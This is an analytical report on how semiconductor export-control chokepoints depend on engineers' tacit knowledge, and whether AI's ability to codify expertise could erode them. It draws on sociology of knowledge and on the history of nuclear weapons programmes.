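# Tacit knowledge and the durability of semiconductor chokepoints as AI learns to codify expertise

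## How chip chokepoints work and why know-how matters to them

A semiconductor chokepoint is an input that chipmakers cannot produce without, that very few suppliers control, and that buyers cannot easily replace. The best-known example is the lithography equipment that prints the finest circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells it, and the Dutch government has kept it out of China since 2019. The United States and its allies use this chokepoint and several others to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

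How long such limits can last depends partly on machines and money, and partly on the know-how of the engineers who build the machines and run the factories. Industry analysts often describe much of this know-how as tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down. If they are right, a rival who steals the blueprints still cannot build the machine. AI systems might change that if they learn to capture expert skill and pass it on.

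### From design to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of electrical switches, called transistors, on its surface. Firms such as Nvidia, which own no factories, first design the circuit with specialised software, then send the files to a factory, or fab. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023).

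The fab works on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. It builds up the transistors, and then the wiring above them, by repeating one cycle. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the photoresist with ultraviolet light, using a photomask as a kind of stencil. Developer washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it. Between cycles, other machines clean the wafer, polish its surface flat, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, almost all of them automated.

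Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines send light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) through lenses and a thin layer of purified water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nm, which almost every material absorbs, so they steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), one machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts.

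Chipmakers name each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres, although the number no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Fabs normally use EUV for nodes below 7 nm. A fab without it can still make some advanced chips by multi-patterning, which means exposing the most demanding layers two, three or four times with an immersion DUV machine. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 that it had made without EUV machines. The method is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than the Taiwanese equivalent.

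Part of that cost comes from low yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment at any of the hundreds of steps can ruin a chip. A new process usually starts with a poor yield, which engineers raise over months of adjustment. Once the wafer is finished, a packaging plant cuts it into chips, tests them and encases the good ones. For AI processors, the plant also mounts the chip beside stacks of fast memory, which is now a difficult craft in itself.

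### Who controls the scarce steps

Khan (2021), *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, counts more than 1,000 steps in the full supply chain. Rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how leave room for only a few profitable firms at the frontier, Khan argues, and at some steps only one firm remains.

ASML makes every EUV machine on the market. In immersion DUV, its one established rival is Nikon of Japan. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) puts ASML's immersion share at roughly 90%, as do Fedasiuk and Torres (2026). The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts it at 98.7% for 2024, using TechInsights data. The two figures probably describe different years. Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024, when worldwide sales were a little under 100 a year, which leaves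 ASML just under 90%. Nikon sold none in the next nine months. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that it also sold none in its fiscal year 2026, so the higher figure better reflects ASML's current share. A Chinese state-owned firm has also begun low-volume production, with about five machines planned for 2026 against ASML's 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

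*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, puts ASML's share of the market for all lithography equipment, including older types, at about 83%. The market analysts TrendForce (2025) put it at about 94% for 2024. The difference matters less here because Nikon and Canon compete mainly in machines for older nodes.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5% of the world's contract-chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. The research firm IDC (2026) forecasts a 44% share for TSMC in 2026, using a wider market definition that includes firms manufacturing their own designs.

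Japanese firms matter most in materials and in some of the equipment used around lithography. According to Khan, China can get advanced photoresists and photomasks only from the United States and its allies. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese producers have a market share below 1% in DUV photoresists and have barely begun research on EUV photoresists. If China built an EUV machine that depended on Japanese photoresist, an export ban could still cut off the supply. The House committee estimates that five companies, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, together sell 80–85% of all chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron makes tools for coating, etching and cleaning wafers.

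### Why computing power gives governments a lever

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 AI chips, and Grunewald and Phenicie noted in 2023 that the number used for a typical leading model was growing. Anyone who obtains a copy of the other main ingredients, algorithms and data, can use them, but chips are physical objects made in a handful of fabs. Those fabs depend on machines sold in small numbers. ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion DUV systems in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A government that controls the chip supply can therefore slow the building of powerful AI elsewhere, or attach conditions to chip sales.

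Khan proposed making China's access to chips conditional. The United States and its allies would keep China from making its own advanced chips, then sell it chips freely for civilian use but not for military or surveillance projects. US policy has since leaned towards outright denial. "No way are we going to let them catch up," Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023, as quoted in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the think tank CSIS.

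The chokepoints do have some effect. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's output at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, too little for Chinese AI companies to serve their models to the world. It is less clear how much this shortage holds back the models themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a model that startled investors, on Nvidia H800 chips, which US rules did not restrict until October 2023. R1 is evidence that a good team can do a lot with a limited stock of chips, but because those chips were imported, it doesn't show that China can do without foreign supply.

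The controls began in 2019, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. No EUV machine has gone there since. On 7 October 2022 Washington banned exports to China of AI chips above a performance threshold and restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. That October the United States extended its chip ban to the slightly weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist, and further rules followed in January 2025. Some of the rules cover people and services as well as goods. Chinese fabs can still buy certain immersion DUV machines, but a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop both their sale and servicing. It would give allies 150 days to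 align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The pseudonymous writer @lithos_graphein (2026) reports in *Lithography War* that the bill is now attached to the Senate's defence bill. The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the government opposes the bill's reach beyond US borders, according to Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

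### The argument from know-how

Customs officers can stop a machine at the border, but knowledge is harder to stop, and how hard depends on its form. Explicit knowledge has been set down in words, numbers, drawings or code, so others can copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, but a beginner who follows it with the same flour as a skilled baker may well make a dense loaf, because the beginner lacks the baker's tacit feel for when the dough has been kneaded enough.

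In a fab, the recipe is a file of machine settings. The harder work is finding out why wafers come out faulty, because the cause may lie in the lithography machine or in any of hundreds of other steps. Engineers who have seen many such faults have a sense of where to look first. The AI Futures Project suggests that Chinese chipmakers, which are younger and have mostly been catching up with others, could be worse at telling lithography faults from other faults. That would also hurt China's toolmakers, who need accurate reports from fabs to improve their machines.

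The case that know-how makes chokepoints durable has four premises:

1. Advanced chipmaking depends on know-how.
2. Nobody has written much of that know-how down.
3. It therefore moves only with people and through practice.
4. That movement is slow, and governments and companies can restrict it.

If all four hold, the chokepoint lasts.

Few people in the industry would dispute the first premise. Samsung and TSMC both used ASML's EUV machines when they began mass production at 3 nm in 2022, but reported yields were 10–20% for Samsung and 60–80% for TSMC. Access to the machines can't explain that gap. Know-how may not explain all of it either, since Samsung had also switched to a new and more difficult transistor design. In a 2021 survey of only seven semiconductor experts by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, respondents rated "talent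 with technical know-how" as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They gave it about as much weight as investment, blueprints and inspection equipment combined.

The second premise is shakier, because outsiders easily mistake secret knowledge for tacit knowledge. A process recipe on a locked server is explicit knowledge. It stays inside the company because the company guards it, and a good hacker or a disloyal employee could steal it. After such a theft, only the know-how that nobody has recorded would remain exclusive to the company. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell how much of the company's advantage comes from secret knowledge and how much from tacit knowledge.

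According to the AI Futures Project, Liang Mong Song left TSMC and Samsung for SMIC and brought a group of engineers with him, and together they turned SMIC into a global player. The know-how moved with people, as the third premise requires, but the fact that it moved at all counts against the fourth.

AI could weaken the second premise by helping to write the know-how down. Fab machines record huge amounts of data, and engineers leave notes, messages and fault reports. A system that learned from all this to diagnose faulty wafers as well as a veteran does would hold part of the veteran's judgement in a file. AI could weaken the third premise by giving a newcomer expert guidance at the machine, so that no expert had to move. It could also help a rival work out the know-how through its own experiments, without any transfer. In each case the fourth premise would weaken too, because restrictions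 on the movement of engineers do little to stop the transfer of a file.

The AI Futures Project thinks current coding agents could already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine. Better simulation, automated laboratories and automated researchers could later reduce the number of physical experiments needed or yield more information from each one. The project still expects physical experiments with processes and materials to limit much of the work, and it calls the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty in its forecast.

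The incumbents can use the same tools, and they start with far more data because they have the working machines and the experienced staff. That could widen their lead. But a company that turns its engineers' judgement into software also creates something a thief can copy.

### What written-down know-how would not supply

Grunewald and Phenicie divide the inputs a chip industry needs into five groups: design software and licensed circuit blocks; equipment and materials; explicit knowledge; talent and know-how; and investment. Perfect codification would turn much of the talent and know-how into explicit knowledge, but it would not give a country the equipment and materials it lacked.

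A rival could not build an EUV machine by copying ASML alone. ASML makes only about 15% of the parts, according to TrendForce's 2025 figures, and buys the rest from more than 5,000 suppliers. One of these, Germany's Carl Zeiss SMT, is ASML's only source of lenses and mirrors. ASML told its investors in 2024 that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Even with a complete written account of how ASML assembles and tunes its machines, a rival would still need a factory that can make those mirrors.

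The mirrors are hard to make partly because of what the people at Zeiss know, so the equipment barrier is partly a barrier of know-how at the suppliers. AI that captured this know-how well enough, at enough suppliers, would weaken the equipment barrier too. But each supplier would still have to build its plant, make parts, test them and try again, and the finished machine would then need long trials in a working fab. ASML spent well over a decade on EUV before it could sell machines for commercial production, helped by investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which would later buy the machines.

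Money seems to be China's least binding constraint. A single fab can now cost tens of billions of dollars, but the House committee estimates that China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds. In 2023, Grunewald and Phenicie doubted that the leading Chinese companies could use much more money effectively.

A chokepoint can also weaken while all four premises hold, if the controlling countries sell the machine. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, which Fedasiuk and Torres estimate at close to 90 machines. They expect China's existing fleet to be able to print the 1.6 million AI processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. China acquired this fleet without having to copy ASML's know-how, but still depends on that know-how to keep it running, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and ASML often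 does that work on site in China.

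## Theories of what can and cannot be written down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually can't explain how they do it.

An engineer in a fab may have the same kind of skill. Suppose she rests a hand on the casing of a vacuum pump, listens for a moment and says that the pump will fail within the week. She is usually right, but when a colleague asks how she can tell, she says that it feels rough.

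Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that Polanyi's remark leaves the meaning of "cannot tell" unclear. An engineer may lack the words for a skill today but find them next year, or the skill may be impossible to put into words. She may also be able to explain any one part of the skill but not all of it at once. The difference matters a great deal for a chokepoint, because know-how that nobody has yet put into words can leak as soon as somebody does.

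### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how the know-how for building a new kind of laser spread between laboratories. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

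Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. A go-between who had never built the laser was no help, even one who "had all the particulars".

Builders often didn't know why their lasers worked. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains one case. The laser needs a very fast electrical pulse, and a long wire slows the pulse down. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Scientists who had seen a working laser copied its builders and mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, so their wire was short, though they didn't know this mattered. Laboratories could also mistake an unimportant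 detail for an essential one. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed precise machining. A British laboratory found the machining impossible, but an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles included enough to prove the achievement but never enough to let others repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study therefore shows that incomplete papers failed, but not that a complete paper would. A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, then changed the electrode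 material. Collins published before the result was known.

He also acknowledged that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version. A rival who is good enough at physics may not need to learn from the original builders.

### What software or a robot could carry

Other scholars took the idea up, including in studies of nuclear weapons. Collins himself came to think that his early work had run different things together. In a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge:

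- **Relational knowledge** is what people could tell but don't, because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the learner needs to hear. Much of the laser builders' know-how was of this kind. Software can carry it once somebody records it.
- **Somatic knowledge** is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for it: a cyclist who leans at an angle α while moving at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by the formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Software alone could state the rule, but would need a machine to act on it.
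- **Collective knowledge** belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, Collins argues, but not judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal before it is unacceptable. As far as he could foresee, neither software nor a robot could carry this kind, though he left open that a future discovery might change that.

Most skills mix all three. The engineer may know that this model of pump always runs hot after a certain cleaning cycle, but may never have mentioned it because nobody asked. She can feel with her hand when a pump is running rough. Whether a rough pump justifies stopping a machine full of wafers depends on what her fab currently tolerates, which newcomers learn by working there.

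Relational knowledge is broader than "tacit" knowledge in the ordinary sense, since it includes secrets that insiders have written down. Collins finds it the least theoretically interesting of the three kinds, but Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on it because the line between tacit and explicit is most ambiguous there. For chokepoints, it may well be the most important kind, because it is the easiest for a rival to obtain.

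An earlier case shows how much of an apparently mysterious skill can be relational. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes attempts to measure the quality factor of sapphire, a number that expresses how long a crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Moscow group reported values up to 400 million, but for about 20 years no laboratory elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. A Glasgow group passed 100 million in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow physicist.

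The visitor hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group had been using. He used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the waiting time, and made tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. Each of these practices could be described in a sentence once someone realised that it needed saying. The right amount of grease on the thread was harder to describe. A Russian book mentioned that pork fat helped, but the experimenters had no words for how much to use, only what one of them called a "feel" for it. With a gauge that measured the film of grease, they might have been able to state the amount as a number.

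Collins lists four ways such procedures become routine. People reveal things to each other through contact. Scientists come to understand what they had been doing without realizing it. A skill spreads as more people learn it, even though nobody can state it. The fourth is that somebody builds a turnkey device that makes the skill unnecessary. Toolmakers do this whenever they build a correction into a machine, so the buyer benefits from the know-how without having to learn it.

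Thornton objects that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task the person performs. A cyclist's knowledge doesn't become less tacit because a robot can ride a bicycle. The objection seems philosophically right, but a rival only needs to keep the pumps running, not to know what the engineer knows, and a machine that did the task in a completely different way would work just as well.

### Too expensive to write down

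In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Cowan, David and Foray were sceptical of the idea of tacit knowledge. They argued that much of what people call tacit is knowledge that nobody has found it worthwhile to codify. Codification has a high initial cost, because someone must work out the right categories, settle on terms and write it all down, but copies then cost almost nothing. It is worthwhile when many people will use the result and the practice won't soon change.

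In the pump example, suppose the engineer would need 200 hours to write a guide to failing pumps, and the guide would save each recruit ten hours. If the fab will hire only 15 recruits before it replaces the pumps, the guide would save 150 hours, less time than it takes to write. The fab therefore leaves it unwritten, and her knowledge looks tacit. If an AI system instead drafted the guide from recordings of her work and she spent 20 hours correcting it, the fab would save a net 130 hours, even though her knowledge had not changed.

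Cowan and colleagues also warn that a skill can seem tacit even when it has been written down. Members of a group may have learned from a manual years ago and stopped consulting it. An outsider who watches them work sees no manual and concludes that the knowledge is tacit. Interviews in which engineers call their work an art are therefore weak evidence about how much of it anyone could write down.

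If this view is right, the amount of tacit knowledge in an industry depends partly on the tools for recording it. In *Economics of knowledge codification*, Steinmueller makes the general point that the boundary of tacit knowledge moves as codification technologies improve. Even when knowledge becomes easier to write down, a company may leave it unwritten because it fears theft, and an engineer may do the same to avoid becoming easy to replace.

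In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) replied with three criticisms. First, the economists had blurred the difference between knowledge about the world (know-what) and skill (know-how). A recruit who has read that a worn bearing feels rough, for example, still has to learn how rough is too rough. Second, sorting practical knowledge into codifiable and uncodifiable is misleading, because most of it is a mixture and it almost always loses something when written down. Third, they denied that codification is always progress. A fab that turned its engineers' habits into a standard procedure, for instance, might be slower to notice when a new process made the procedure wrong.

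The reply does not refute the argument about costs, but it limits what follows from it. Writing the guide is one cost, and turning a reader into a competent engineer is another. AI that drafts documents lowers the first, but to lower the second it would have to coach people while they practise or do the work itself.

### What the learner must already know

Even a perfect guide helps only a reader who already has the skill to use it. This prior skill in using outside knowledge is called absorptive capacity, a term the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made well known in 1990. They argued that a firm's own research both produces new results and keeps the firm able to recognise, understand and apply other people's. A firm that stops doing research in a field may therefore lose the ability to copy others' work in it.

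The laser study fits this. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had and partly on luck. One Canadian scientist saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of the electrical properties of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. Only his previous experience let him see this.

AI advice might help strong firms most, because experienced engineers ask better questions and notice bad answers. But a system that explains every term and checks every step could also supply some of the background that weaker firms lack. The theory in its original form suggests that strong firms would benefit most.

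### Rules that nobody has stated

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, used Polanyi's remark to explain what computers had and hadn't automated. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written, so programmers can't automate a task this way if people can't state the rules they follow when doing it. Autor called this constraint Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper.

Programmers built the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s by interviewing experts and turning their answers into code, as Collins (2024) recounts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. The programs lacked whatever the experts couldn't put into words, and they went out of date unless somebody kept rewriting them.

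Machine learning avoids the need to interview experts, and Autor discussed it as a way round Polanyi's paradox. Suppose a fab collects vibration recordings from a thousand pumps and the date each pump failed. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its first predictions of those dates are poor. After each prediction, a training program compares it with the actual date and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the network predicts failures well, though nobody has stated a rule. In 2014 Autor doubted how far this approach would go, because even recognising a chair, which computers now do easily, seemed to require reasoning about what the object was for.

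The fab could train the network on the engineer's verdicts instead of the actual failures. The network would then copy her judgement, including her mistakes. A network trained on failures might learn to use signs she has never noticed, but failures are rare in a well-run fab, so examples take a long time to collect.

A network like this doesn't codify the skill in the usual sense, because nobody can read the rule off the weights. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge themselves. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which tacit knowledge depends on the causes inside a system that produce its answers, and the system doesn't have to state any rules. Yet anyone with access to the weights could copy them in minutes. The argument that tacit knowledge moves only with people depends on the assumption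 that knowledge can't be copied if nobody can state it, and that assumption doesn't hold for a trained network.

Language models may also be able to put into words some of what experts leave unspoken. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) report that a model that had studied examples of expert tutoring wrote better advice for novice tutors than the experts did.

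Collective knowledge is the hardest case, though Collins is now more open to the idea that AI could acquire it than he once was. Neural networks come much closer than expert systems to learning as people do, by immersion in a community's language. According to Collins and Thorne, these networks lack access to the spoken discussion within small groups of experts, where new know-how circulates before anyone writes it down. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model sitting in on such a group and learning from it, but they think it would first need something like an apprenticeship in the wider field. They also expect that there will always be unwritten knowledge, because each advance brings new tricks that people pass on by word of mouth before anyone understands them.

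The point about access holds however capable the model is, because it cannot recover an unrecorded conversation by reasoning. But reasoning can sometimes make the conversation unnecessary. For example, a good physicist could have worked out from the TEA laser's circuit diagram that the wire had to be short.

### Four ways to capture a failing pump

A vibration sensor on the casing would measure what the engineer feels more precisely than her hand can, pick up frequencies she can't hear, and run all night. But someone would still have to decide which readings signal trouble. If her judgement rests partly on a faint smell of hot oil, the sensor would miss that.

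A maintenance log contains what people thought was worth recording, perhaps a date, a replaced bearing and the word "noisy". It would rarely include the pumps a technician checked and decided to leave alone, although those decisions are much of the skill.

A model trained on both could link a vibration pattern to a failure ten days later, and a company could install it in every fab it owns on the same afternoon. The model would be less reliable under new conditions. A new pump design or a different gas could change the vibrations, and the model might keep giving confident answers that no longer applied.

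A colleague who worked beside her for six months would learn most of the rest. He would put his hand where she puts hers, notice which alarms she ignores, and learn when the shift manager will accept a stoppage. He could also ask her why. But this is slow, she can train only a few people at a time, and a competitor might hire him. If she wore a microphone and talked through her decisions to a language model, the log would include some of what only the colleague learns now, though it might take longer to capture when the shift manager will accept a stoppage.

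### What each theory predicts about AI

The theories lead to different expectations, which the evidence from weapons programmes, factories and experiments can support or undermine.

| Theory | Prediction about AI | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational knowledge (Collins) | AI that records and questions experts moves much of their know-how into files, while new know-how keeps appearing at the frontier | Newcomers with full records do no better than newcomers with published papers |
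| Somatic knowledge (Collins) | Sensors and robots take over one task at a time, often by methods that no human uses | Tasks with good sensors and ample investment still need a skilled hand |
| Collective knowledge (Collins) | AI does worst at judging what a particular team will accept, unless it takes part in the team's conversations | A model trained only on documents judges as well as insiders do |
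| Codification costs (Cowan and colleagues) | Firms write down far more once AI makes it cheap | Writing becomes cheap and firms still depend on the same few people |
| Know-how as skill (Johnson and colleagues) | AI spreads facts faster than competence, and people still need practice | Novices with AI guidance match experts without practice |
| Absorptive capacity | The most capable firms and engineers gain most | Weak recipients gain as much or more |
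| Machine learning as the answer to Polanyi's paradox | AI matches experts wherever enough examples with known outcomes exist | AI with plenty of good examples still falls well short |

Most of these theories allow that AI could do well at an old task with plentiful records. They disagree more about new work, where few examples exist and experts are still learning what matters. Chip chokepoints depend on this kind of new work, so AI's success at a settled task is weaker evidence about whether they will last than its success on a six-month-old manufacturing process.

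## Nuclear weapons programmes as evidence

Nuclear weapons programmes are a long-running test of whether a country can build a difficult technology from documents. The United States published an outline of its wartime bomb project in 1945, spies and allies passed on far more, and governments tried to keep experienced designers from helping other countries. If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first.

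Later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than the first American one. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi tried to explain why in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which MacKenzie reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They studied the history of the wartime American laboratory at Los Alamos, interviewed weapons designers, and compared the programmes that followed in other countries.

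### What designers knew beyond the documents

By early 1943 physicists had worked out the idea of an atomic bomb, and some thought the rest would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, expected that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Some of the growth came from a production task the laboratory took on, but much came from engineering the physicists had assumed would be simple.

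The Los Alamos case alone can't show how much of the missing knowledge was tacit, because some of it may have been ordinary engineering knowledge that the physicists lacked. More direct evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The interviews covered only unclassified matters.

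Nuclear weapons laboratories spent decades putting their expertise into software. Their simulation programs ran to as many as a million lines, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's (1995) newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Designers still insisted that somebody had to judge which results to trust. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured force of an explosion. One designer tried to put all this judgement into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish their training. Interviewees estimated that the whole country had 50 to 70 experienced designers in the late 1980s.

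The factories also depended on the designers. When a part arrived with a small scratch, the plant often couldn't tell from the written specification whether the part would still work, so it asked the designers. Those at Livermore dealt with 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Many of the interviewees had a motive to exaggerate the importance of their judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and could argue that it would destroy judgement gained from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, and that the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, didn't claim the programs were enough. A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these people had worked on sophisticated weapons, close to the limits of performance, where small errors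 matter most. Simpler designs tolerate larger errors. This limitation matters less for chips, because a leading-edge manufacturing process also runs close to its limits.

### Programmes that began with somebody else's design

The third body of evidence is the time that each country needed. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the programmes they believe succeeded, including these seven:

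| Programme | Start | First explosion or weapon | Years | Known help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists joined the project |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |
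| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet case comes closest to a pure test of how useful stolen documents are on their own. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the first American bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Unlike engineers copying a captured aircraft, they had no original to take apart. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. He recalled that Soviet scientists "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

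The documents did save some effort, because the team could pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. It's hard to say how much of the four years was due to missing know-how, because the country also had to create an entire nuclear industry while recovering from the war. And a team working from stolen papers has good reason to redo the calculations anyway, since it can't be sure the papers are right.

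Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. But between them they had not covered every part of the project, and they could know what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. An early plan called for fewer than 400 staff at the whole atomic research establishment, which covered reactors as well as weapons. By 1952 Britain's programme employed more than 5,000 people, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The attempted copy took five years and differed from the original. Part of the delay was bureaucratic, because other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

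Britain's experience complicates the idea that know-how moves with people. The laser builders whom Collins studied often needed only a visit or two to acquire it, but one person could understand a whole laser. In a large project, hundreds of specialists each hold part of the know-how, so a rival that hires twenty of them gets only what those twenty know.

The Soviet Union sent advisers to China in the 1950s, but their Chinese counterparts remembered the weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Some of the knowledge China missed was relational in Collins's sense, meaning that the advisers could have shared it but didn't. By contrast, according to US officials, Pakistan received a complete and tested design from China but still took several years to master part of it. The evidence on Pakistan is thin because it rests on officials' statements about two secret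 programmes.

Livermore's early failures are better evidence of the risks of new designs than of the difficulty of copying old ones. Its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, yet its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until 1955. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, treats the failures as a sign of how little use documents are on their own, but Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme succeeded in its first test, which they admit counts against a strong version of their argument.

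The later step to a hydrogen bomb was also easier to repeat. Three of the four countries that followed the United States took less time over it than the Americans did. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for a country's first device. After that, the country has a trained organisation that can absorb or work out the rest.

### Losing the knowledge again

If making nuclear weapons depends on what living people know, a society could in principle forget how to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "uninvention". If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the textbooks and drawings would survive, but the tacit knowledge might die with the last designers, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it.

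The claim comes with heavy qualifications. The successors would know that a bomb was possible, which would spare them much doubt. They could draw on the skills of the civilian nuclear industry and might find a cruder route that needed less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore say that lasting disarmament would also depend on control over nuclear materials and on governments no longer wanting the weapons. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) goes further, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

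A milder loss of knowledge can happen while the laboratories stay open. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Some senior staff left, and interviewees remembered that those who remained began to believe whatever the simulation programs predicted. Without tests, they could not catch the programs' mistakes. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. A model trained on a fab's old data carries the same risk of undetected error, although a working fab produces new measurements every day that can be used to check it.

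The best-documented loss was accidental. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material codenamed Fogbank for the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Years later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish them and found that it no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the GAO's explanation that the NNSA had kept few records and that "almost all staff with expertise on production had retired or left".

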